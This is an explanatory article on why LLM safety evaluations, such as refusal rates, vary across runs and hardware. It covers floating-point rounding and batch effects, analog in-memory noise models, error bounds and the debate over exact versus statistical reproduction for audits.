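# Inexact and analog hardware and the reproducibility of AI safety evaluations

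## How the same model can give different answers to the same safety test

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how the model responds to requests for dangerous or otherwise unwanted help. Testers send it a fixed set of prompts, collect the answers and report a rate, most often the share of harmful requests that the model refused. This rate is of little use if nobody can reproduce it. The same model, given the same prompts under the same settings, can answer differently on a second run, partly because of the hardware. Digital chips round their numbers, and the total error depends on the order in which they add them. Analog chips, which are much rarer, multiply by passing currents through physical devices, and noise in those devices affects the result. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for a verdict on safety and about what "the same result" should mean when the arithmetic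 may not be exact.

### One request, from prompt to verdict

Suppose a tester asks a model how to get onto a neighbour's wifi without the password. Software first cuts the request into tokens, short pieces of text (a word, or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes one score for every token in that vocabulary. These scores are the logits: the higher a token's logit, the likelier that token is as the next piece of the answer. The usual formula for turning logits $z_i$ into probabilities is

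$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, sets how widely the probability spreads over the candidates. The software chooses one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the answer ends.

One way to choose the next token is to draw it at random with these probabilities. Two runs will then often give different answers because of the sampling alone. Greedy decoding instead always takes the token with the highest logit. It is also called temperature zero, because as $T$ shrinks toward zero the formula puts all the probability on that token. Greedy decoding has no random step, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text, and evaluators who use it commonly report a single run.

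In practice the text can still change where two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the leading candidates at the point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The top-two margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, was about 0.12 in the first run and almost zero in the second. A token flip is a change in the chosen token caused by arithmetic error alone. If the candidates had been "Sorry" and "Sure" at the start of the answer about the wifi, a token flip could have determined whether the model refused.

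A judge then labels the answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The judge may be a person, but for large prompt sets it is often another language model. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and had a judge model mark each answer REFUSE, PARTIAL (some information, with caveats) or COMPLY. Judges differed on the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, with one labeling 83.1% as refusals and another 79.3%. A single judge can also label the same text inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text five times for 154 of the prompts, and the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of those. So a verdict flip, meaning a change in the label for one prompt between two runs or two machines, does not by itself prove that the model's answer changed.

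In an audit of a deployed model, an outsider checks a claim about what a company is serving. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing broadly, as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" by people with access to non-public information. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for "checking whether a deployed model is as claimed", and an auditor of this kind may see only the model's text output. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes the fraud such an auditor is looking for, in which a provider bills every request as a call to one model but secretly answers some of them with a cheaper one. Honest providers also choose their own temperature, default instructions and software, usually without documenting the choice, which makes the audit harder.

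A published refusal rate is useful to the public only if the model people use behaves like the one that was tested, and an auditor can detect a swapped model only by knowing how much the original model's answers vary. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid. The serving stack is an obvious candidate for those conditions. It includes the hardware, number format, batching and kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip) used to run the model. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, observes that safety evaluations often treat the stack as fixed background, and shows that changing it can, in rare cases, turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

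### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer rounds each real number to a fixed number of significant bits, much as scientific notation keeps a fixed number of digits. The FP32 format keeps 24 bits, FP16 keeps 11, and BF16, which is commonly used to run language models, keeps 8. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores as roughly 1.00012004 and both FP16 and BF16 store as 1.

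Rounding alone would not spoil repeatability, since the same number rounds the same way each time. The trouble starts with addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows it in two lines:

- (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means $10^{20}$. Near that value, neighbouring numbers in Python's 64-bit floating-point format are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 doesn't change it, and subtracting 1e20 then gives zero. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. In school algebra, the answer would be 0.1 wherever the brackets were placed.

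The numbers inside a model don't have to be that extreme for the order of addition to matter. Yuan and colleagues also add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a format with no number between 1 and 1.0078125. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of about 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result. Coarse rounding may also explain the different results for "know" and "have" in the two runs. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, the entire difference between the runs was about one rounding step.

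Computing each logit takes a long series of such sums, because a model consists mostly of matrix multiplications and each entry of a product is a sum of many terms. A GPU, the parallel processor on which most models run, may split a long sum into pieces, add up each piece, and then combine the totals. The split determines the order of addition and can depend on what else the machine is doing. Servers usually group requests into a batch, so that one pass through the model yields a new token for each request, and a kernel may split its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. Another user's request for a recipe can therefore change the last bits of the logits in the answer about the wifi, although no information passes between the two requests. Engineers can write batch-invariant kernels, which avoid this effect, but the usual kernels are not batch-invariant.

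### Multiplying with currents

Analog in-memory computing replaces the digital multiplication with a physical one. A digital chip fetches the model's weights from memory and multiplies them as numbers. An analog chip leaves the weights where they are, each one stored as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory device in a grid. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, a group at IBM Research, describe the sequence. Digital-to-analog converters turn the inputs into voltages on the rows of the grid. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, which is Ohm's law. The currents from all the devices in a column flow together, and so they add:

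$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$, $G_{ij}$ the conductance of the device where row $i$ meets column $j$, and $I_j$ the total current in the column. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of the column turns that current back into a number.

If a column has two devices, of 10 and 5 microsiemens, and their rows are at 0.2 and 0.1 volts respectively, the column should carry 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 microamperes. If the smaller device ended up at 5.5 microsiemens when the chip's owner wrote the weights, the column carries 2.55 microamperes, and the product is 2% too high for as long as that weight stays in place.

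Currents within a column add up all at once, so there is no order of addition to affect the result. However, the devices are imperfect and introduce other errors. Some errors arise when the weights are written and stay with the chip, some arise anew at each reading, and the converters at both ends also round. Analog machines still have some floating-point error too. In the design that Büchel and colleagues assume, the grid handles only the multiplications by fixed weights, while digital units do the rest in FP16, including the attention step, in which the model relates tokens to one another.

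The capacity of analog chips is still small. Büchel and colleagues put the networks validated on recent analog chips at under 50 million parameters. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reported in late October that the chip company TetraMem had just sent its MLX300 design for manufacture. The design holds up to 64 million 4-bit parameters, and its target uses include small language models. *CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a partly analog accelerator in simulation on Mistral-7B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters as the MLX300 can hold. Most current evidence about safety tests on analog language models also comes from simulated chips.

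### Four comparisons

When a tester repeats an evaluation and gets a different answer, the test conditions may have differed between runs. It helps to distinguish four comparisons.

Even rerunning a model on the same machine, the mildest change between tests, can produce different answers. A digital machine generally gives the same result when its workload is exactly the same. Thinking Machines multiplied one pair of matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. But the load on a public service keeps changing, which changes how requests are batched and can change the output. Getting different outputs from the same model, prompt and settings on repeated runs is called run-to-run nondeterminism. It also occurs in offline research. Larsen ran each prompt five times with greedy decoding and got byte-identical answers for 73.4% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% from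 Qwen 2.5 7B. An analog machine varies even under an identical workload, because its devices give a slightly different value each time they are read.

Moving to another digital machine changes the kernels and how the sums are split. Yuan and colleagues ran models under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16 with greedy decoding, one small reasoning model's score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these configurations. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so this spread amounts to fewer than three of them, and the answers run to thousands of tokens, whereas a refusal may take a sentence. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities rather than output text, using three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. The variation was negligible for probabilities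 near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model is almost evenly split between two tokens, their probabilities fall in that middle range.

Changing the number format changes the size of the rounding error, and in the AIME experiment the spread for that reasoning model disappeared in FP32. It can also change the model itself. A provider who compresses 16-bit weights to 4 bits to save memory replaces nearly every weight with a nearby value, and reordering the sums can't restore the original weights. Auditors count this as a substitution. One of the cases the rank-based test has to detect is a provider serving a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it in place of the original. Checking whether a 16-bit model's refusal rate holds for its 4-bit copy is therefore at least as much a comparison of two models as of two machines.

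Moving a model to another analog chip can also change its answers, even if nobody meant to change the model. Writing the same weights file to two chips produces two slightly different sets of conductances. Büchel and colleagues stress that the noise profile varies from chip to chip and that designers cannot model it efficiently during training. Repeating a test many times on one chip averages out the noise that changes with each reading, but it doesn't measure the fixed errors on another chip.

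### What counts as the same result

The problem is older than language models. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) counts a computation as reproduced when the two results are consistent, but the standard for consistency depends on the computation. The report says researchers can reasonably expect bitwise identical numbers in most cases. Where parallel floating-point arithmetic legitimately produces small differences, agreement within an accepted range may be enough, but only if someone understands the numerical analysis well enough to set that range. Statistical estimates are consistent if they match within sampling variation.

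Carried over to a safety test with 1,000 prompts, these become three standards:

- Exact reproduction requires identical outputs: the same 1,000 answers, character for character.
- Tolerance reproduction requires outputs within a stated error bound. A checker might recompute the logits and accept any that differ by less than the bound. The wording can still diverge where two tokens nearly tie, so a limit on the numbers is not yet a limit on the text.
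- Statistical reproduction requires the same distribution of outputs. If a model refuses each prompt with probability 0.9, chance alone moves the total by about nine either way, so 900 refusals in one run and 893 in another agree, even if the runs differ on which prompts the model refused.

Thinking Machines favor the exact standard and call it "defeatism" to accept small numerical differences. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, a system for checking work done on other people's computers, argue that correctness should be defined approximately, because GPUs of different makes will never match to the last bit, even when their operators are honest. Yuan and colleagues advise anyone with enough computing power to sample many runs and report the mean with error bars, and anyone limited to a single greedy run to use FP32. The National Academies caution that a second run of faulty code will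 match the first and still be wrong, which is a problem mainly for the exact standard.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code for developers of the most advanced models, treats reproducibility as a mark of rigorous evaluation and defines it as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" from the same data, code and conditions. It does not define "consistent", so it leaves open whether an evaluation has been reproduced when two laboratories measure the same refusal rate but get different transcripts.

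## What error bounds and noise models say about inexact arithmetic

Inaccuracy is the distance between a computed result and the exact one, while variation is the distance between the results of two runs. If a chip's multiplier always returns 7 for 3 × 3, running the same safety test on it twice gives the same answers both times, though an exact chip might give different answers. A chip with noisy arithmetic could be closer to the exact result on average and still produce two different transcripts. Most of the mathematics concerns inaccuracy. It limits variation only indirectly, since two results within some distance of the exact value are within twice that distance of each other.

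### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Approximate computing means accepting inexact results in exchange for speed or lower power. Ben Khadra (2017), in *An introduction to approximate computing*, sorts its techniques partly by whether the same input always gives the same output. Quantization is deterministic in this sense. If a format holds only multiples of 1/16, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.125 on every run. Approximate multipliers, which leave out some of the logic of a full multiplier, usually repeat their errors too. Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* that the error of such a circuit is a deterministic function of its two inputs. They then model the error as a random variable, which can mislead, because the randomness is in which inputs the circuit receives, and a second run with the same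 inputs has the same errors.

A floating-point sum also repeats as long as the order of addition does, and on a busy server that order often changes.

Timing errors come from voltage over-scaling, which *Approximate Computing Survey, Part I* (2023) defines as lowering a circuit's supply voltage below its nominal value without changing the clock speed. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so the slowest signals may not arrive before the clock ticks, and the circuit then records a wrong bit. In an adder, the slowest signal is usually the carry, which may have to pass through every digit, as it does in 9,999 + 1. The highest bits therefore tend to fail first.

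Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, simulated errors caused by voltage scaling in a grid of 8-bit multipliers that add their products into 24-bit totals. With uniform transistors, nearly all the errors fell in the top seven bits of the total. With a realistic worst case of manufacturing variation, they reached down to the twelfth bit. Errors in the top seven bits are large, since even the lowest of those bits is worth 131,072, eight times the largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers.

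Researchers model the timing of these errors differently. *CREATE* (2026), which found the same concentration in high bits in an older chip technology, treats them as transient and simulates them as random bit flips. Maras and colleagues expect many of them to persist, because a regular grid uses its slowest paths constantly, and a path that is too slow will fail repeatedly. Measurements on FPGAs, chips whose wiring the user can reconfigure, suggest a mixture of both. According to *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs* (2020), each FPGA's memory has its own pattern of faulty locations at low voltage, which results from how that chip was manufactured. But *On the Impact of Device-Level Techniques on Energy-Efficiency of Neural Network Accelerators* (2021) reports that an undervolted FPGA became more accurate as it warmed up. The same test on the same chip could therefore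 give different results at different temperatures.

Timing errors are probably a minor concern on today's GPUs. *On the Impact* found that temperature had no effect on a GPU, though the experimenters could not lower its voltage below its safety margin. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) produced errors in an undervolted GPU, but measuring them required multiplying two arrays of numbers a billion times. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, which holds a number's significant digits, and few were in the exponent, which sets its scale. A trained image classifier's accuracy barely changed, though accuracy can stay the same while some individual outputs change.

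### Measuring the error of an approximate circuit

Engineers describe an approximate circuit by comparing it with an exact one. *An Accurate and Efficient Method to Calculate the Error Statistics* (2017) starts from the error distance, $|S^* - S|$, where $S$ is the exact result and $S^*$ the approximate one. Three measures follow from it:

- The error rate is the share of inputs for which the error distance is not zero.
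- The mean error distance is its average over all inputs. Some authors call this the mean absolute error.
- The worst-case error is its largest value over all inputs.

Suppose the multiplier that returns 7 for 3 × 3 handles numbers from 0 to 3 and gets every other product right. It needs less hardware than an exact multiplier because 7 fits in three bits and 9 needs four. It errs on one of the 16 possible input pairs, by 2, so its error rate is 1/16, or 6.25%, its mean error distance is 2/16 = 0.125, and its worst-case error is 2. A circuit that always sets the last bit of the product to zero errs by 1 on the four pairs in which both numbers are odd. Its error rate is 25% and its mean error distance is 0.25, but its worst-case error is only 1, so which circuit is better depends on the use.

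The same conflict appears in circuits of a realistic size. *Designing Approximate Arithmetic Circuits with Combined Error Constraints* (Češka, Matyáš and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 27,000 automated searches for low-power 8-bit multipliers. Circuits designed for a low error rate did badly on the other error measures, and vice versa. Mean and worst-case error conflicted much less. When the search capped the mean error, the worst-case error never exceeded 3.2 times the cap.

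These averages weight every input pair equally, but in a neural network some pairs occur more often than others. Češka and colleagues note that in some networks most multiplications are by zero, so a circuit that multiplies by zero without error may perform better than its mean error suggests.

They also track the signed mean error, which shows whether a circuit tends to guess high or low. A truncated multiplier, which drops the low-order part of the calculation, always guesses low. This bias matters because a model adds up thousands of products. If each of $m$ products has an error with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors are uncorrelated, Alahakoon and colleagues derive the expected squared error of the sum:

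$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\varepsilon_k\Big)^2\right] = m\sigma^2 + m^2\mu^2$$

In a sum of $m$ products, errors that scatter around zero partly cancel, so their contribution to the squared error grows with $m$, while the contribution of a bias grows with $m^2$ because a bias never cancels. With 4,096 products, a bias 1/64 as large as the spread adds as much squared error as the spread does.

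Alahakoon and colleagues conclude that bias dominates in practice. They injected artificial errors into three image classifiers and saw accuracy fall from above 80% to below 10% at the worst settings. But by their formula, at the top of the range they tested ($\mu = 3 \times 10^{-5}$, $\sigma = 2 \times 10^{-3}$), the spread contributes nearly eight times as much as the bias in a sum of 576 terms. Their conclusion holds for a multiplier whose bias is large enough relative to its spread, which a designer has to check case by case.

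### The worst case for rounding

The standard description of floating-point rounding covers every machine that follows the usual rules. One operation on two numbers gives the exact result times $(1+\delta)$, where $|\delta|$ is at most $u$. The unit roundoff $u$ is the largest relative error from rounding one number. It is $2^{-24}$ in FP32, $2^{-11}$ in FP16 and $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%, in BF16.

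In a dot product, the sum of $n$ products $x_i w_i$ of inputs and weights, every product picks up one rounding when the machine multiplies, then one more each time the machine adds something to a total containing it. That makes at most $n$ roundings, whatever the order of addition. If $nu$ is less than 1, multiplying $n$ factors of the form $(1+\delta)$ changes a number by at most a fraction $\gamma_n$, which gives

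$$|\text{error}| \le \gamma_n \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i w_i|, \qquad \gamma_n = \frac{nu}{1-nu}$$

The bound applies to every order of addition, so two orders can differ by up to twice the bound if one result is at the top of the permitted range and the other is at the bottom. In the BF16 example, the exact sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is 1.0043. One order gives 1.0078, which is 0.0035 too high, and the other gives 1, which is 0.0043 too low. With two additions, the bound allows each result an error of about 0.0079.

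The bound is weaker than it may look because the sum on its right-hand side uses absolute values. Weights and inputs have mixed signs, so a dot product is usually much smaller than the sum of its terms' absolute values. If the weights and inputs are drawn independently from normal distributions centred on zero and $n$ is 4,096, that sum is about 40 times the typical size of the dot product. FP32 has $nu \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ at that length, so the worst-case error is about 1% of a typical output.

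A length of 4,096 is common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The number format of the running total, called the accumulator, makes an enormous difference there:

| Accumulator | $u$ | $nu$ for $n = 4096$ | Worst-case $\gamma_n$ | $\sqrt{n}\,u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| FP16 | $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2 | none | 0.031 |
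| BF16 | $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | 16 | none | 0.25 |

For BF16, $nu$ is 16, so the condition $nu < 1$ fails and the bound doesn't apply. The actual error can also be large. Suppose every product is exactly 1 and the machine adds them one at a time in BF16. The total is correct up to 256. Above that point, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and the total stays there for the remaining 3,840 additions. If the machine instead adds the ones in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets exactly 4,096.

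Hardware that multiplies BF16 numbers usually accumulates in FP32, partly to limit rounding error. The product of two 8-bit significands has at most 16 bits, so it fits in FP32 without rounding, and the additions introduce only tiny errors. The hardware then rounds the total to BF16 once.

The final rounding to BF16 explains why reordering a sum often has no visible effect and sometimes has a comparatively large one. Suppose two orders give FP32 totals of 1.003905 and 1.003907. The midpoint between the BF16 numbers 1 and 1.0078125 is 1.00390625, so the first total rounds down to 1 and the second rounds up to 1.0078125. Rounding has turned a difference of two parts in a million into a difference of 0.8%. If both totals had been on the same side of the midpoint, they would have rounded to the same number. The chance that two totals round to different numbers is roughly the gap between them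 divided by the spacing of BF16 numbers. That is about 1 in 4,000 here, but a model computes a great many dot products for every token.

### Treating rounding errors as random

The worst-case error occurs only if every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction, which almost never happens. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, found that for FP16 sums of 1,000 terms or more, the worst-case bound could not guarantee a single correct digit, although the actual error was only about 1%. Their analysis instead assumes that rounding errors average zero and are independent of one another. The errors then accumulate like a random walk, so 4,096 of them typically add up to about 64 times the size of a single error (64 is the square root of 4,096).

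Their bound has the same form as before, with $\gamma_n$ replaced by

$$\tilde\gamma_n(\lambda) = \exp\left(\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u + \frac{nu^2}{1-u}\right) - 1 \approx \lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$$

The approximation holds when $\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$ is small. The number $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. For a dot product, the bound holds with probability at least

$$1 - 2n\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda^2(1-u)^2}{2}\right)$$

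At $n = 4096$ and $\lambda = 6$, this probability is about 99.99%. The bound in FP32 is $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$, a tenth of the worst-case bound. In BF16 it exceeds 3, which is still too large to be useful, so the argument for accumulating in FP32 holds even under these more favorable assumptions.

Even this bound seems looser than necessary. Higham and Mary ran 5,000 single-precision trials on dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the bound held with $\lambda = 1$ in all but one trial. Yao and colleagues use $\lambda = 4$ for the sums inside a neural network and quote a confidence of 99.93%, but the differences they measured between GPUs are smaller than that bound allows.

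A probability like 99.99% is roughly the share of dot products for which the bound will hold, if their rounding errors behave as the assumptions require. It is not the chance that a second run will agree with the first, because rounding is not random. Higham and Mary list ordinary cases in which the assumptions are false, such as sums of small integers, which have no rounding error, and they justify the model by how well it predicts real errors.

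They also show it failing. In one experiment they added 100 million products of random numbers between 0 and 1 in single precision. After about a million terms, the total was so large that many additions no longer changed it. Each of those additions rounds down, so the errors no longer averaged zero, and they soon exceeded the bound. In FP16 the same thing starts at around 10,000 terms. In another experiment all the products were equal, so long runs of additions had identical rounding errors, and the total error again grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$. Adding 4,096 ones in BF16 breaks both assumptions, because once the total reaches 256, every addition has the same negative rounding error. The total error then grows in proportion to the number of terms, as it does with a biased multiplier.

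Most dot products in a language model accumulate less rounding error than this, because positive and negative terms keep the running total small. In *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, Higham and Mary prove a much smaller bound for data whose mean is zero or close to it. They also replace the assumption that errors are independent with a weaker one, that each error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were.

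### Noise in an analog multiplication

Analog errors are much larger than FP32 rounding errors and have several sources. Büchel and colleagues distinguish static noise, which stays the same across inferences, from dynamic noise, which varies.

The static part is mainly programming noise. To store a weight, the chip sets a device's conductance, reads it, nudges it toward the target and repeats. Some error remains when this process ends, and it stays until someone writes the weight again. The dynamic part includes read noise, the fresh random fluctuation in devices and circuits each time the chip reads them. It also includes drift, a slow fall in conductance that is most noticeable in phase-change memory (PCM), which stores a value in the mix of crystalline and glassy material in each device. The weight that the chip actually uses at time $t$ is then roughly

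$$\hat W_{ij}(t) = d_{ij}(t)\,(W_{ij} + P_{ij}) + R_{ij}(t)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the programming noise, drawn once, $R_{ij}(t)$ is the read noise, drawn at each reading, and $d_{ij}(t)$ starts near 1 and shrinks as the device drifts. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, multiply each layer's output by a single gain to undo the average loss from drift. Any difference in drift between devices remains.

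The converters add errors of their own. A converter with $b$ bits and a range from $-\beta$ to $\beta$ turns an input $x$ into

$$x_q = \frac{\beta}{2^{b-1}-1}\;\mathrm{round}\left(\mathrm{clamp}(x,-\beta,\beta)\cdot\frac{2^{b-1}-1}{\beta}\right)$$

where "clamp" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With 8 bits there are 127 steps on each side of zero, and the rounding error is at most about 0.4% of $\beta$. That resembles the BF16 figure, but a floating-point error shrinks with the number and this one does not. An input a tenth the size of $\beta$ could be off by 4%. A wider range makes the steps coarser, and a narrower one cuts off more of the large values. Designers usually fix the range in advance, since computing it afresh for each input is expensive in hardware. On its own, a converter with a fixed range repeats its errors exactly. After a noisy multiplication,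 though, a current near the boundary between two steps may fall on either side.

For the weights, the usual simplification ignores where the noise comes from and adds a random amount to each weight:

$$\hat W_{ij} = W_{ij} + \gamma\,W_{\max}\,\tau_{ij}, \qquad \tau_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $W_{\max}$ is the largest absolute weight in the channel (the set of weights that produces one output), $\tau_{ij}$ is drawn from a Gaussian (bell curve) with standard deviation 1, and $\gamma$ sets the noise level. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the rounding constant $\gamma_n$. Büchel and colleagues trained their models with $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.03.

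The noise scales with the largest weight because a device has a limited range of conductance, and the chip needs a scale factor $s$ that fits the largest weight into that range. Karfakis and Gupta write the output error as $s\,\Delta G\,u$, where $\Delta G$ is the error in the conductances and $u$ is now the input, not the unit roundoff. A single very large weight therefore increases $s$ and the effect of every device error in the array.

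Suppose the noise is 2% of the largest weight, and the largest weight is three standard deviations from zero in a channel whose weights are independent and average zero. If the weights have standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the noise on each has standard deviation $0.02 \times 3\sigma_w = 0.06\,\sigma_w$. The output and its error then have typical sizes of

$$\sigma_w\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.06\,\sigma_w\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

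The error is therefore about 6% of the typical output, roughly 15 times the maximum relative error from rounding a number to BF16 (0.4%). The length of the dot product cancels out, so a wider layer has no more relative error.

With programming noise, a single chip would repeat this 6% error exactly on every run. Two chips with the same weights file would have independent errors, and their outputs would typically differ by about 8.5% (6% times $\sqrt{2}$). With read noise, two readings on one chip would differ by that much. The Gaussian formula is the same in both cases, so a tester cannot use it to determine whether the difference will appear between readings on one chip or only between chips.

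The 6% is the noise level multiplied by the size of the largest weight in standard deviations. If one outlier sat at ten standard deviations, the error would be 20%. Engineers therefore work on the distribution of the weights as well as on the devices. Büchel and colleagues clip large weights during training. Karfakis and Gupta leave the trained model's function unchanged but store its weights in a rotated form, which spreads each large weight over many devices. In the two models they measured, rotation cut the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight by factors of 2.5 and 2.9.

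### When an error has no upper limit

Each rounding error has a hard limit of $u$, though nobody expects the error in an actual sum to come near the worst case. Analog error modeled as Gaussian has no such limit, so any bound on it must be stated with a probability and depends on how many errors it has to cover.

If the error has a standard deviation of 6% of the typical output, one output differs from its exact value by at most 18% of the typical output with probability 99.7%. A layer with 4,096 outputs should therefore have about 11 outside this limit. To cover all 4,096 at once with 99% confidence, the limit has to grow to about 4.7 standard deviations, or 28% of the typical output. The hardware also imposes physical limits, because conductances are bounded and the converters cut off extreme values. But those limits are about as large as the largest output the converter can represent,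 which is too large to be useful as a tolerance.

The type of noise also determines what the probability is taken over. For read noise, it is taken over readings, so an output that exceeds the limit on one run will probably be within it on the next. For programming noise, it is taken over devices and chips, so an output that is off by four standard deviations on a particular chip will still be off by the same amount the next day.

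### How well the models fit real chips

The simple Gaussian gives every weight the same noise, and real devices do not behave that way. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, use a more detailed formula for programming noise:

$$\sigma_{ij} = c_0 W_{\max} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k \frac{|W_{ij}|^k}{W_{\max}^{k-1}}$$

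Earlier researchers fitted the noise model's coefficients to measurements from a 64-core PCM chip. With these values, the noise is 1.4% of the largest weight for a weight of zero, nearly 5% for a weight a third as large as the largest, and almost 12% for the largest weight. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest lies at three standard deviations, the typical noise is about 4% of the largest weight. This doubles the error in the worked example to about 12% of the typical output, so assuming 2% noise is, if anything, optimistic for that chip.

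A noise model fitted to one chip describes that chip's technology. Büchel and colleagues used a noise model from the same chip. They also tried one from resistive memory, a different kind of device, and found its noise stronger overall. They ran further simulations with the PCM noise scaled up by 1.5 and by 2. Chowdhury and colleagues say that more bits and better calibration can reduce converter error, but that nobody can control programming noise after fabrication.

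Noise models describe some analog errors poorly. The wires in an array have resistance, so when many devices in a column conduct at once, the voltage sags along the wire and each device passes less current than it should. This effect, called IR-drop, is deterministic because the same inputs and conductances produce the same sag, but it depends non-linearly on all the inputs together. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, found it to be the most significant circuit imperfection in their design. When they fine-tuned two language networks with simple Gaussian noise, the networks became resistant to read noise and converter error, but less so to IR-drop.

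Their own model calculates the voltage sag (IR-drop) for each set of inputs and adds read noise as a separate random term. They matched the read noise to measurements of real PCM devices. The IR-drop results agreed almost exactly with a detailed circuit simulation, but they did not compare them with a manufactured chip.

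## The case for exact reproduction

An error bound limits how far two results can differ, but digital hardware also allows a stricter standard, under which they don't differ at all. Supporters of exact reproduction see run-to-run nondeterminism in a digital machine as the result of a reversible engineering choice to favor faster kernels over repeatable ones. They also argue that nobody can properly check or debug a test without replaying it bit for bit.

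Suppose a model refuses the request about the neighbour's wifi on Monday and complies on Tuesday, after a software update. If the old stack produced the same bits on every run, the update must have caused the change, and an engineer can undo its parts one at a time until the refusal returns. If the old stack varied from run to run, the change may be due to chance, and the engineer has to repeat the test many times on both versions. Thinking Machines compare accepting small differences to loosening the tolerance on a failing software test, which can hide a real bug. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built largely at Microsoft Research, lists safety audits among the tasks that require bit-level reproducibility but gives no reason specific to safety.

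### Why a busy server changes the bits

Thinking Machines point out that the forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into logits, usually combines the GPU cores' partial sums in a fixed order. An identical batch then gives identical bits. This usually rules out a common explanation for the variation, which is that each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core finishes first.

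The order of additions changes with the size of the batch. In one demonstration, a single row of numbers was multiplied by a large matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in outputs as large as 1.7 million, though repeating either calculation gave the same result each time. Batch size on a public service depends on how busy it is, which users cannot see, so a machine that gives consistent results for a given batch size can seem to answer at random.

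This diagnosis has at least one exception. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with no other requests in the batch, and the text still varied. At one point a logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, a difference of one BF16 step, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. The variation disappeared when they turned off NVIDIA's default attention kernel. Batch invariance therefore helps only if every kernel already gives the same result each time it runs on identical input.

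### Three sums to fix

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, define batch invariance formally. Let $F_n(X)_i$ be a kernel's result for request $i$ in a batch $X$ of $n$ requests. The kernel is batch-invariant if

$$x_i = x'_j \;\Longrightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

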